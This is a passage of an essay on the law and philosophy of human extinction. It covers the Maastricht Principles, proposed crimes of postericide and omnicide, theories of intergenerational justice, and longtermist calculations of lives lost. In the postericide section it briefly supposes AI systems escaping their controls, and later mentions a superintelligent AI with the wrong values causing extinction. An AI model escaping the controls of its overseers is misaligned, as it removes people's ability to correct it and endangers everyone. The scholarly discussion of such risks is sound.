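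In all four rulings, the judges assumed that people would exist in the future and asked what the climate would be like for them. None of the courts had to consider a danger that might prevent those people from existing.

### The case against "future generations"

Some lawyers think that appealing to future generations does more harm than good. In *Against future generations*, Stephen Humphreys of the London School of Economics examined the history and rhetoric of thinking in generations, including the ideas of sacrifice and legacy. He concluded that the appeal to future generations in climate debates obscures critical boundaries, such as the one between the people who caused the damage and those who suffer from it. A farmer who lost her house to a flood last year and a shareholder in an oil company both belong to "the present generation", and it seems wrong to tell the farmer that her generation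 owes sacrifices to the next.

Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla replied to Humphreys in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), drawing on indigenous law and environmental cases to argue that discussion of relations between generations is broader and more subtle than he allowed. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh also helped draft the Maastricht Principles. Peter Lawrence, another legal scholar, replied separately, and Humphreys answered them all in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

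Emily Jones of Newcastle University argues in *No Future for Future Generations* (abstract on the blog International Law Reporter, 2025) that international environmental lawyers include only some humans when they speak of future generations. She also objects that the concept excludes all other species.

The Maastricht drafters anticipated some of this criticism. The Principles require states to remedy present injustices as part of their duty to future generations, and to correct the vastly unequal control of resources among people alive today. Basson and colleagues argue that future generations are particular people and groups, not "an amorphous collectivity", and that some of them will inherit their ancestors' disadvantages. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the idea of future generations must hide inequality, although politicians who invoke it rarely mention inequality.

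Humphreys wrote about climate change, and his criticism applies less directly to extinction, which would make everyone alive a victim. But some people would still profit from a dangerous technology while others only bore its risk. A campaign focused only on humanity's future would obscure that difference just as much.

### People who never join the class

The Maastricht Principles protect future victims of extinction who have not been born yet. If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2100, most of its victims would be people born after 2026. Under the Principles, a government that created a substantial risk of such a catastrophe today would already be violating those people's right to life. General Comment 36 supports the same conclusion less clearly, so the Principles help anyone who wants to use human rights law against slow-moving dangers.

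By contrast, extinction would not violate the rights of the people who would have been born in 2101 or later. If the catastrophe happens, they are not among the generations that "will exist", so they never had rights under the Principles. If it does not happen, they will be born, and there will have been no extinction to violate their rights. A representative could tell a court that these people face a substantial risk, but it would be the risk of not existing, and the Principles contain no right to exist.

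The drafters had good reason to limit the class to people who will exist. Deleting the words "but will exist" would not solve the problem, because the class would then include everyone who could possibly be born, and every decision not to have a child would disappoint some of its members.

A better way to close the gap would be to identify a victim that already exists. The Genocide Convention of 1948 provides a precedent, because it prohibits imposing measures intended to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The victims are the group and its living members, so a court doesn't have to ask what the unborn children lost. The Maastricht Principles give rights to peoples as well as individuals, and their preamble describes human generations as an "unbroken continuum". A lawyer could argue from this that every people has a right to continue, and that human extinction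 would violate this right for all peoples at once.

But genocide requires an intention to destroy the group, which someone who accidentally caused human extinction would lack. The argument would also treat the loss of humanity as the sum of losses to particular peoples, so for someone who belonged to no distinct people, the only loss counted would seem to be their own death.

### A crime of endangering humanity

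The political theorist Catriona McKinnon focuses instead on the wrongdoer. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), she proposed a new international crime, postericide, which consists of "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Her University of Exeter page still lists it among her current projects.

McKinnon defines humanity as near extinction when some mechanism is at work that would kill everyone if it continued, because population size alone can mislead. Early humans may once have numbered between 2,000 and 5,000, and a single disease or environmental disaster could have wiped them out. An equally small population might be safe if benign machines managed its reproduction. Humanity would be near extinction even with billions of people alive if a physics experiment were going to destroy the planet tomorrow. A person commits postericide by creating such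 a mechanism or making one worse.

McKinnon gives two climate examples. In one, a narcissistic US president withdraws from the Paris Agreement and China follows. The agreement survives but achieves little, and the world warms by 7°C. In the other, a company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, then collapses in a financial crisis, and temperatures shoot up when the spraying stops. McKinnon blames the leaders of states and large companies, whom a court could try as individuals for what their organisations did, and not ordinary people going about their daily lives.

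As with drunk driving, the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone died. The crime also doesn't require a victim who is personally affected, so it avoids an obstacle to claims based on the right to life. Many countries punish people for creating dangers, but McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. Punishing recklessness would also depart from that law's focus on intention.

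McKinnon does not claim that the law should protect later lives. She considers several accounts of why total extinction would be bad, including Parfit's, and doubts that international criminal law could rest on any of them. The law, she writes, "does not aim to prevent human extinction per se". She justifies it by the damage to human security, meaning people's reliable access to safety, food, health and other basic goods. The victims are people who live through near extinction, some of them not yet born. On this account, criminalizing postericide would make extinction less likely without treating the loss of later lives as a harm.

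McKinnon tests this with a world in which most people freely stop having children. Humanity would be near extinction within a century, and the last people would be very insecure. If each person had a right to security that others had to uphold, individuals would have a duty to have children, and people without children would violate even their own rights. She finds this unacceptable, so she prefers to treat security as a public good that protects everyone's rights, like clean air. This avoids a duty to have children but makes the victim of the crime harder to identify.

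The philosopher Larry May holds that an international crime must harm humanity by attacking people as members of a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority. Postericide would not qualify, because it threatens everyone alike. McKinnon answers that this is the weakest part of May's theory, since any serious violation of someone's basic rights treats them as less than an individual. She prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that widespread violations of basic rights are enough, which avoids the odd result that a crime is not international because it endangers too many people.

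Her reasons fit a slow collapse much better than a sudden end. If the physics experiment killed everyone painlessly tomorrow, nobody would live through years of hunger or disorder. The danger would still meet her definition, but it would damage people's security for only a day, and they might not even know about it. Most people would think this at least as bad as a long decline that some of humanity survived. The deaths themselves may explain that judgment, or the loss of future lives, but the damage to security explains little of it.

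AI creates another difficulty. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for when people should act against a danger without knowing its precise probability. The possible loss must be massive, the costs of prevention must not be excessive, people must understand well how the loss would happen, and the conditions for it must already be building up. She puts AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. A developer charged with postericide could therefore use her test as a defence. Evidence that AI systems had escaped their controls would weaken that defence, but prosecutors would still have to explain how such an escape could kill everyone.

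Defining the forbidden conduct would be hard for the same reason. Lawmakers can set an alcohol limit for drivers because they know how often drivers at a given blood alcohol level kill people, but no comparable statistics exist for human extinction. Criminal law is supposed to tell people in advance what is forbidden, and without a clear limit a president or company director might not know which decisions were criminal.

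A rival proposal is the crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, which *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* presents as distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. According to the abstract, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the crime urgently needs its own treaty because new technologies could allow states and even small groups to cause human extinction on their own. Omnicide would be easier to define than postericide, and few governments could openly oppose a ban on it. However, it requires intent, so it would cover a terrorist who released an engineered virus to kill everyone but not a company that took a one in ten chance of killing everyone for profit. If extinction is more likely to come from that kind of recklessness, the crime has to cover it too.

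Neither proposal has become law. The International Criminal Court would be the natural place for such trials, but the United States, China and Russia are not members. McKinnon is unsure whether states should adopt the crime she proposes, even if the moral argument for it succeeds. Adopting it might weaken a fragile system of international criminal law. Those most likely to commit the crime are rich and powerful, and the threat of prosecution might lead them to hide what they were doing, which would make the danger worse.

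## The last generation and theories of intergenerational justice

Lawyers who defend the rights of future people assume that there will be some, as do most philosophers who write about justice between generations. One way to see how much depends on this assumption is to imagine a last generation and ask what anyone did wrong. The answer may depend on how humanity ends, so the case needs four versions.

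- In the killing, a small group releases an engineered virus that kills everyone, including the group itself.
- In the accident, a physics experiment goes wrong and everybody dies in their sleep, at once and without pain.
- In the choice, all adults freely decide to have no children, and everyone who is still a child decides the same later. The last person dies of old age about a century after the last birth.
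- In the infertility, a small group adds a chemical to the world's water that makes everybody permanently infertile but does no other damage. People live out their normal lifespans, though many of them wanted children.

The killing and the accident involve both the deaths of living people and the loss of later lives, while the choice and the infertility involve only the loss of later lives. Births and deaths are the same in the choice and the infertility, so anyone who thinks the infertility is worse must point to something that happened to the living.

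### What a last generation owes

The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work on the subject, asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", unaware of their own place in it, including their wealth, talents and religion. They know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Because they might live in a poor early generation or a rich late one, they have to settle how much each generation should save for the next. Rawls called the result the just savings principle.

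For Rawls, savings include factories, machines, knowledge and institutions such as courts. He did not fix a savings rate. He thought that poor societies should save little and richer ones more, and that once just institutions were secure, a generation need only maintain them.

It is hard to explain why people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would save for later generations. Earlier generations have already saved or failed to, and no agreement can change that, so a selfish group would save nothing. In 1971 Rawls avoided this problem by assuming that the people choosing care about their immediate descendants. He later dropped the assumption and required them to choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

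Neither version gives them a reason to forbid a last generation. People can care deeply about any children they have without thinking they must have some. Under the later version, they look back from a generation that exists. If an earlier generation had ended humanity, they would not be there to choose. They would therefore object only to a delayed danger, such as a weapon their ancestors built that goes off in their own lifetime.

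Rawls considered letting everyone who might ever live take part in choosing principles of justice, but thought this stretched the imagination too far. People who did not know whether they would be born might want as many births as possible, and accept a crowded, poor world to improve their chances. This is close to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, and is a second reason to leave merely possible people out.

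The just savings principle therefore has little bearing on how humanity ends. The killing and the infertility are unjust under other parts of Rawls's theory, because both violate basic liberties that protect a person's body. The choice violates nobody's liberty. Whether the accident is unjust depends largely on what the experimenters knew and whether the people at risk had any say.

The principle does have a use within the last generation. Someone aged 35 when births stop will still have 50-year-olds around at the age of 85, but the last baby will turn 70 in a world where everyone else is older. The older people would therefore owe the youngest something like savings, in the form of medicines, stores of food, and machines that a few old people could run without help. If they used everything up because nobody was coming after them, they would treat the last-born unjustly.

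One could object that this reading of Rawls is too narrow, because he described society as a system of cooperation that continues from one generation to the next with no fixed end, and he gave families the job of raising the citizens who keep it going. But he was describing the kind of society for which he sought principles. That description could give a government a reason to support parents, but it would hardly justify a duty to have children, which would override liberties that Rawls put before almost everything else.

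Sufficiency theories hold that justice requires everyone to have enough for a decent life. The killing and the accident are unjust to those who die too young to have had enough. The infertility is unjust if a decent life includes the chance to raise children, as many people think it does. The choice is acceptable if the last-born have what they need. None of this implies a duty to have successors, and sufficiency can even seem to favour extinction. If ten billion people were born in the next century and 1 percent fell below the standard, 100 million people would not have enough, compared with none if nobody were born.

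Defenders can answer that sufficiency is about how to treat people, and that nobody should use it to rank futures by the number of failures. That seems right, but it may leave no reason to prefer a future with people to one without, as Meyer accepted about his own threshold.

Other theorists give each generation an equal claim to the Earth's resources. The idea goes back to John Locke's condition that whoever takes from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others. If 1,200 tonnes of a metal must last three generations of 100 people each, everyone may use 4 tonnes. If the first generation has no children and humanity dies out with it, its members may use 12 tonnes each, and everyone who ever lives still gets an equal share.

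One could add a rule against reducing the number of sharers for one's own gain. It would apply to a gang that killed its neighbours for their metal, since the neighbours lose their shares. It is harder to apply to childless people, who take nothing from anyone. Equal shares alone would not condemn the infertility either. The killing or the accident could be condemned as unequal only if years of life were among the things to share, and then the young would have the main complaint.

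### The complaints of the living

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, developed a form of contractualism that covers more than shares of resources. On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a rule that permits an act, one asks how badly the rule could affect any single person and compares that person's complaint with the complaints others would have if the act were forbidden. Many small complaints do not add up to a large one, and an objection on behalf of nobody in particular does not count.

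In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to human extinction. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She concluded that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which concern existing people.

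People who never exist cannot complain about the decision that prevented their existence, because they never have lives that could go badly as a result. The end of civilisation is an impersonal loss, but it can still matter indirectly through its effect on someone, such as a mathematician who learns that nobody will ever read her proof.

Everyone who is killed has a strong complaint, and the killers could have no equally strong reason for killing them. The accident is painless, but each person still loses years of life and whatever they had planned to do with them. Experimenters who ignored a warning would have wronged everyone, but if nobody could have foreseen the danger, there may be no wrongdoer. In the infertility case, people lose control over their own bodies, and many lose the family they hoped for.

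If everyone agrees to stop having children and the last people cope well, nobody has a complaint, so it is permissible to let humanity end. If some of the last people suffered badly from loneliness, one would have to compare their complaint with that of a person whom a rule against extinction would force to become a parent, and forced parenthood usually seems the heavier burden.

The contractualist test of whether anyone could object to an act is suspect when the act causes extinction, because extinction removes the people who might have objected. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) criticize the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence, and argue that contractualism doesn't require it. Contractualists already consider people who do not exist yet, since a person born in 2150 can object to a rule that lets us bury leaking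 waste. If a good life is good for the person who lives it, perhaps a possible person can also object to a rule that would deprive them of that life.

Finneron-Burns could reply that the person born in 2150 will exist when the waste leaks, whereas a person who is never conceived will never exist. Letting possible people complain also creates a problem. If a couple stops at two children, their possible third child would lose an entire life, and since contractualists compare complaints one at a time, hardly any burden on the parents would be large enough to outweigh that loss. Anyone who accepts such complaints has to explain why they are weak in this case but strong when humanity is at stake. The obvious explanation is that so many more people would miss out, but this relies on adding up different people's complaints, which Scanlon rejects.

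### Does humanity have a value of its own?

Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides these positions into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views, and considers how proponents of each would judge an extinction caused by a superintelligent AI with the wrong values. On an equivalence view, such as Finneron-Burns's, extinction is only as bad or wrong as the way it comes about. On a further-loss view, the end of humanity is itself an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better, at least in one respect, if there were no more people.

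In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that extinction would be a further loss, without attributing any claims to the unborn. He compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to something of final value is to sustain it. People who value tigers in this way want the species to survive, but needn't want as many tigers as the forests can hold. Frick can therefore think extinction a great loss without thinking that couples should have more children whenever the children would be happy.

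On this view, all four versions involve the same loss because humanity ends in each. The killers and the poisoners also wrong living people. In the version involving choice, nobody is wronged, so it is a good test of Frick's idea. Someone who is sad about that ending, even though everyone in it was content, may be responding to the value Frick describes.

Frick also discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection to the popular belief that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome called this neutrality "greedy" because it can prevent real harms from making the world worse overall. Suppose a disaster kills a million people and also changes how many children are born. If the difference in births makes the world neither better nor worse, but does not leave it exactly equal in value either, we may be unable to say that the world with the disaster is worse. The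 same could happen with the killing, which combines billions of deaths with the supposedly neutral absence of all later people. Contractualists largely avoid this problem by asking whom an act wrongs before they ask which world is better.

*Why prevent human extinction?* calls theories like Frick's "additional value views" because they add something to the goodness of the lives that people would live. Such views must specify what is added. Owen Clifton questions one similar answer, that postponing extinction matters if it ensures that rational activity continues. His abstract, published by Queen's University, starts from two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that many people think we have reason to make people happy but none to make happy people. The second is that utilitarians struggle to explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not,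 because a dystopia with enough people might contain more happiness. Clifton argues that the appeal to rational activity faces similar and more robust objections. The second objection seems to carry over, since the inhabitants of a dystopia can reason too.

Frick has a partial answer, because he values more in humanity than reasoning. In one of his examples, each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. The species survives, but its sense of history, its traditions and the bond between parents and children are gone. A dystopia could also destroy much of this, and on Frick's view it would then not preserve all that makes humanity worth sustaining.

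But the richer the description of humanity, the easier it is to make humanity valuable by definition. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that many people seem to include their reasons for valuing humanity in the meaning of the word. Frick's view also gives only rough guidance about population size. A few thousand people with a shared history might preserve most of what he describes, and it is unclear how much worse it would be to lose the rest.

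In *Unfinished Business*, Jonathan Knutzen (2023) argues that extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. He contrasts this with the view that the main loss would be the welfare people could have enjoyed. He argues that certain further cultural developments would make human history more "collectively meaningful", and that an early end would prevent them.

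Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if a collective history is meaningful in the way an individual life is, the resulting reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. The comparison with a single life raises doubts, because people can lead meaningful lives and die with much left undone, and it is difficult to say what humanity would have to finish before it could stop.

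### Living without successors

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, began with how people would feel if they knew that humanity was going to end. In one of his examples, you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, all humans have become infertile. Scheffler thinks most of us would be dismayed in both cases, even though neither shortens our lives, and that many activities would seem pointless, such as research into a disease that will take fifty years to cure.

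In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. He doesn't deny that people are selfish or terrified of death. But people who expect to die can go on caring about other things, he argues, whereas the imminent disappearance of humanity would threaten their ability to care about anything much.

Scheffler's argument matters most in the infertility case. The group that poisoned the water also damaged the lives of people who never wanted children, because their work and causes depend on there being future people too. In the choice case, the loss is smaller if people have genuinely accepted the end, although some might discover too late how much of what they did depended on successors. In the accident case, people die before they can feel dismay. Their unfinished projects still fail, but their early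 deaths would have stopped many of those projects even if humanity had survived.

An obvious objection is that everyone knows humanity will die out eventually, yet few people despair about it. If a distant end does not make a scientist's work pointless, it is unclear why a closer one should. Scheffler's defenders can answer that the date matters because most projects need only a few generations of successors. A cure for cancer would be well worth finding if it helped people for a thousand years. This answer seems good, but it limits the reason to care about humanity's survival. A generation that could count on a thousand years of successors would have little reason of this kind to want a million.

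Toby Handfield, an Australian philosopher, argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the particular attachments and projects of the final few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but expects these to reverse eventually and favour hastening extinction. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between what they owe to those they love and a duty to let the species die out.

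Finneron-Burns can accept much of this, because the dismay harms living people and she already counts psychological trauma. Scheffler's observation therefore strengthens the contractualist case against the infertility, but it gives contractualists no argument on behalf of the unborn. It also gives some reason against the choice, if people underestimate how bleak the last decades would be.

### Debts to the dead

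A generation's unanimous choice to end humanity is the hardest case for anyone who accepts what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone whom it wrongs. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard accept the claim for the sake of argument and look for victims among the dead. They argue that our forebears sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and that a generation that ended humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

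Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is dying through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting what he gave. More generally, if someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

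In this argument, the reason comes from what the givers sacrificed, whereas the obligation to predecessors that Meyer described concerned the valuable things they handed down. The argument also covers a broad group, including doctors who died fighting epidemics and rebels who died fighting slavery.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns criticized the argument. One of her objections is that wasting a sacrifice betrays nobody's trust, because trust requires an agreement and we have made none with the dead. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed you.

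Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours have betrayed you, but perhaps with adequate justification, since giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. You trusted them to respond to moral reasons, and your wishes as such do not bind them. This matters because many of our ancestors made sacrifices for empires or creeds that we have no duty to revive.

She also asked when a sacrifice counts as worthwhile. It is unclear what it would mean to realise the full benefits of, for example, eradicating smallpox, which has already saved a huge number of lives. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that worthwhileness comes in degrees, so it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile. Whether we are obliged to do so depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how great a burden helping would place on us, and how well that burden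 fits with what we are already disposed to do.

Finneron-Burns's other objection is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. The good that our forebears made possible is meant to go to future people, which requires that coming into existence with a good life can benefit someone. Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they assume this, but say that even people who accept the No Complainants Claim, that nobody has a complaint about never being created, can accept it. Those people can still agree that a good life is good for whoever has it, and in Kaczmarek and Beard's argument the duty to preserve that good is owed to the dead.

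In support, Kaczmarek and Beard mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped avert the use of nuclear weapons during false alarms in the Cold War. Because of the non-identity problem, many of us can't say that preventing a nuclear war left us better off. Yet gratitude to these men still seems appropriate, and Kaczmarek and Beard think the best explanation is that their actions were good for us.

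The argument is persuasive as a reason against the killing and against recklessness in the accident, where heeding the dead would demand very little of us. It is weaker in the choice, partly because Kaczmarek and Beard hold that nobody can demand a greater sacrifice from others than they made themselves, and that duties to the past should be broadly in line with our own long-term interests. Raising an unwanted child is a large sacrifice, and it would be hard to show that most of the dead gave up as much for us. Billions of people have also already benefited from their efforts, so less of that effort would be wasted if humanity ended. Conscripts who died in wars they had not chosen made no voluntary gift, though we can owe them other things.

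Most people think that someone who breaks a promise to a dying friend after the friend's death wrongs the friend. Somebody who agrees with Epicurus will deny this, because on that view nobody can wrong the dead.

### Does the date matter?

In 2002, the British philosopher James Lenman raised a more basic doubt about whether it matters when humanity goes extinct. He argued that we can delay extinction but not prevent it. If the last generation will suffer, delay only passes the suffering to other people. From an impartial point of view, it isn't obvious why extinction in the year 12,000 would be better than extinction in 2100. Lenman accepted that we have reasons to want the end to come after our time, because we care about our children and about projects under way. But these reasons come from our own generation's concerns, and any other generation would have reasons of the same kind.

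Lenman doubts that there is an impartial reason to care when humanity goes extinct. The usual objection is that it matters a great deal whether a person dies at eight or at eighty, even though everybody dies eventually. Lenman can reply that the child loses seventy-two years, whereas it is hard to say who loses the extra centuries if humanity ends sooner. Frick would answer that humanity does, and a utilitarian would answer that the lost lives themselves make the difference. Lenman's doubt is therefore mainly a challenge to say which answer one accepts. Anyone who rejects both needs another impartial reason to care about the date.

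Another, more practical reason to delay extinction is that preparation could reduce the last generation's suffering. With a few centuries to prepare, people could build machines to care for the old, reduce their numbers gradually and end in something like a voluntary extinction, whereas a sudden end might resemble a killing. This reason applies even if later lives count for nothing, but only until a gentle ending is available.

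The accident in the table happens after the experimenters ignore a clear warning. An unforeseeable accident would cause the same losses but would not be an injustice. The entries for Frick, Scheffler and Lenman are based on the premise that killing or sterilising people is wrong, which none of the three disputes.

| Theory | Killing | Accident | Choice | Infertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Unjust to the dead, because of their basic liberties | Unjust to the dead, who had no say in the risk | No injustice if the last-born can support themselves | Unjust to the people made infertile |
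| Sufficiency | Unjust to those who died before they had enough | Unjust to those who died before they had enough | No injustice if the last-born have enough | Unjust to the infertile, if a decent life includes the chance to have children |
| Equal shares | Unjust mainly to the young, and only if years of life count as a share | Unjust mainly to the young, and only if years of life count as a share | No injustice | No injustice in the shares |
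| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Wrongs the dead | Wrongs the dead | Wrongs nobody if the last people cope | Wrongs the infertile |
| Frick | Wrongs the dead; humanity's value is a further loss | Wrongs the dead; humanity's value is a further loss | Wrongs nobody, but humanity's value is a loss | Wrongs the infertile; humanity's value is a further loss |
| Scheffler | Wrongs the dead, whose projects also fail | Wrongs the dead, whose projects also fail | Wrongs nobody; some loss of purpose for the living | Wrongs the infertile, including those who wanted no children |
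| Kaczmarek and Beard | Wrongs the dead and the forebears who made sacrifices | Wrongs the dead and the forebears who made sacrifices | Wrongs the forebears, though other reasons may outweigh this | Wrongs the infertile and the forebears who made sacrifices |
| Lenman | Wrongs the dead; the early date adds nothing impartially | Wrongs the dead; the early date adds nothing impartially | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs the infertile; the early date adds nothing impartially |

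## The longtermist calculation of what extinction costs

Lenman asked for an impartial reason to care about when humanity dies out. Longtermists answer that every extra century contains billions of lives, most of them probably worth living. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was similar to the longtermists'. As Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*, Parfit most valued the future that extinction would take away.

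### Testing Parfit's three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the question to several groups of people. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because the word "peace" might appeal to people for other reasons, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. They also had it kill 80 percent of people instead of 99, to make recovery seem plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying.

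The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, and each person saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The 196 Oxford students and the 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause saw only two of the versions. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit that the greater difference was between 80 percent of people dying and everyone dying.

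| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

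Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims, whose numbers are similar in the two catastrophes, and forgot about the long term. The zebra version supports the explanation about victims, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The sterility version supports it less clearly, because the American result did not differ significantly from that of the plain version. The reminder roughly doubled agreement with Parfit in both countries, which supports the explanation that participants forgot about the long term.

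Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder, since participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. That is possible, but the reminder covered only one side of the question and did not mention that the smaller catastrophe would kill more than six billion people. The last version of the question also makes Parfit's view much easier to accept, because it describes a world without war, crime or sadness, and even then a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans disagreed. The answers of people who already work to prevent extinction show that the question detects a real difference in outlook, but they do not show which outlook is correct.

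### Counting the later lives

To compare the deaths of the living with the loss of later lives, longtermists multiply the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of extinction. Bostrom was an early user of this method. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarizes his 2003 paper as showing that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, and every year of it is worth the same, then lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years, far more than a delay of one million years would lose.

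Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2013 estimate that humanity's potential is "at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal duration", or ten thousand trillion, which he considered conservative. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives under several scenarios. In the lowest, people stay on Earth for about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion births a century. That gives a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) future lives. The figure rises to 10²⁷ if people settle the Solar System and 10³⁶ if they spread across the Milky Way, and it could reach 10⁴⁵ with conscious computer programs. Because these estimates are so far apart, the average depends almost entirely on the largest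 one that a person takes at all seriously. A 0.01 percent chance of settling the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives, while a 50 percent chance of no future people would only halve the total.

Asteroid detection illustrates the effect of this choice. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument cites an estimate that finding all the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres wide would reduce the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. With the 10²⁴ future people the *Summary* assumes, that would save about three trillion lives in expectation. The figure falls to about 330 with the hundred trillion future people assumed if humanity stays on Earth, and to about a thirtieth of one life if only people alive now count.

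Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even digital ones. Anyone who means only *Homo sapiens* has to leave out the scenarios with digital life. Human extinction might not prevent digital lives, because the machines could outlast us. The earthbound scenario avoids both complications, so it is the best one for working through the calculation.

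Suppose a policy cuts the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. Today 8.3 billion people are alive, and ten billion births a century for a million years would add a hundred trillion more.

Present lives: 8.3 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,300

Later lives: 10 billion × 10,000 centuries × 1/1,000,000 = 100 million

The loss of later lives is about 12,000 times as large as the deaths of the living. Neither figure describes people who could be identified afterwards, because the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody and will almost certainly make no difference. Counting years instead of lives raises the ratio to about 22,000, since people now alive have about 40 years left on average, whereas each later person would lose a whole life, taken as 73 years.

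The same figures can be used to check Parfit's claim about the two wars. After the smaller war, the 83 million survivors would need about five centuries to rebuild the population at 1 percent growth a year, and annual births would average around a fifth of today's number. Some 40 billion people would never be born, about five times as many as the war killed, so on the impersonal view even the smaller war does most of its harm by preventing births. The war that killed everyone would prevent a hundred trillion births, making the difference between the wars about two thousand times the difference between peace and the smaller war.

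Few people seem to set priorities by this kind of calculation. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent but thought it would have to be 30 percent before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. When Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport and car crashes.

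Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the typical threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but did not make people more willing to favour preventing extinction over health care or education. A short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not make them more willing either.

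Neglect of later lives cannot be the whole explanation, because a 5 percent chance of extinction would mean 415 million expected deaths among people now alive. Participants may not have trusted their own estimates, or may have thought that governments could do more about hospitals than about extinction.

### Which assumptions matter

The ratio of 12,000 depends on several assumptions that reasonable people could reject. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what the same one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would then achieve. The cut would save 8,300 present lives in every row. The rows about continuing risk assume that risk instead of a fixed end after a million years.

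| Assumption changed | Later lives saved | Later lives per present life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 12,000 |
| Births halve every century | 20,000 | 2.4 |
| Extinction risk stays at one in six per century | 50,000 | 6 |
| Extinction risk stays at one in 1,000 per century | 10 million | 1,200 |
| One in six for two centuries, then one in 10,000 | 83 million | 10,000 |
| One in six for twenty centuries, then one in 10,000 | 3.2 million | 380 |
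| Later lives count 1 percent less for each year of delay | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Later lives count 3 percent less for each year of delay | 3,300 | 0.4 |
| A life that depends on our choice counts one-hundredth as much | 1 million | 120 |
| Such a life counts for nothing | 0 | 0 |

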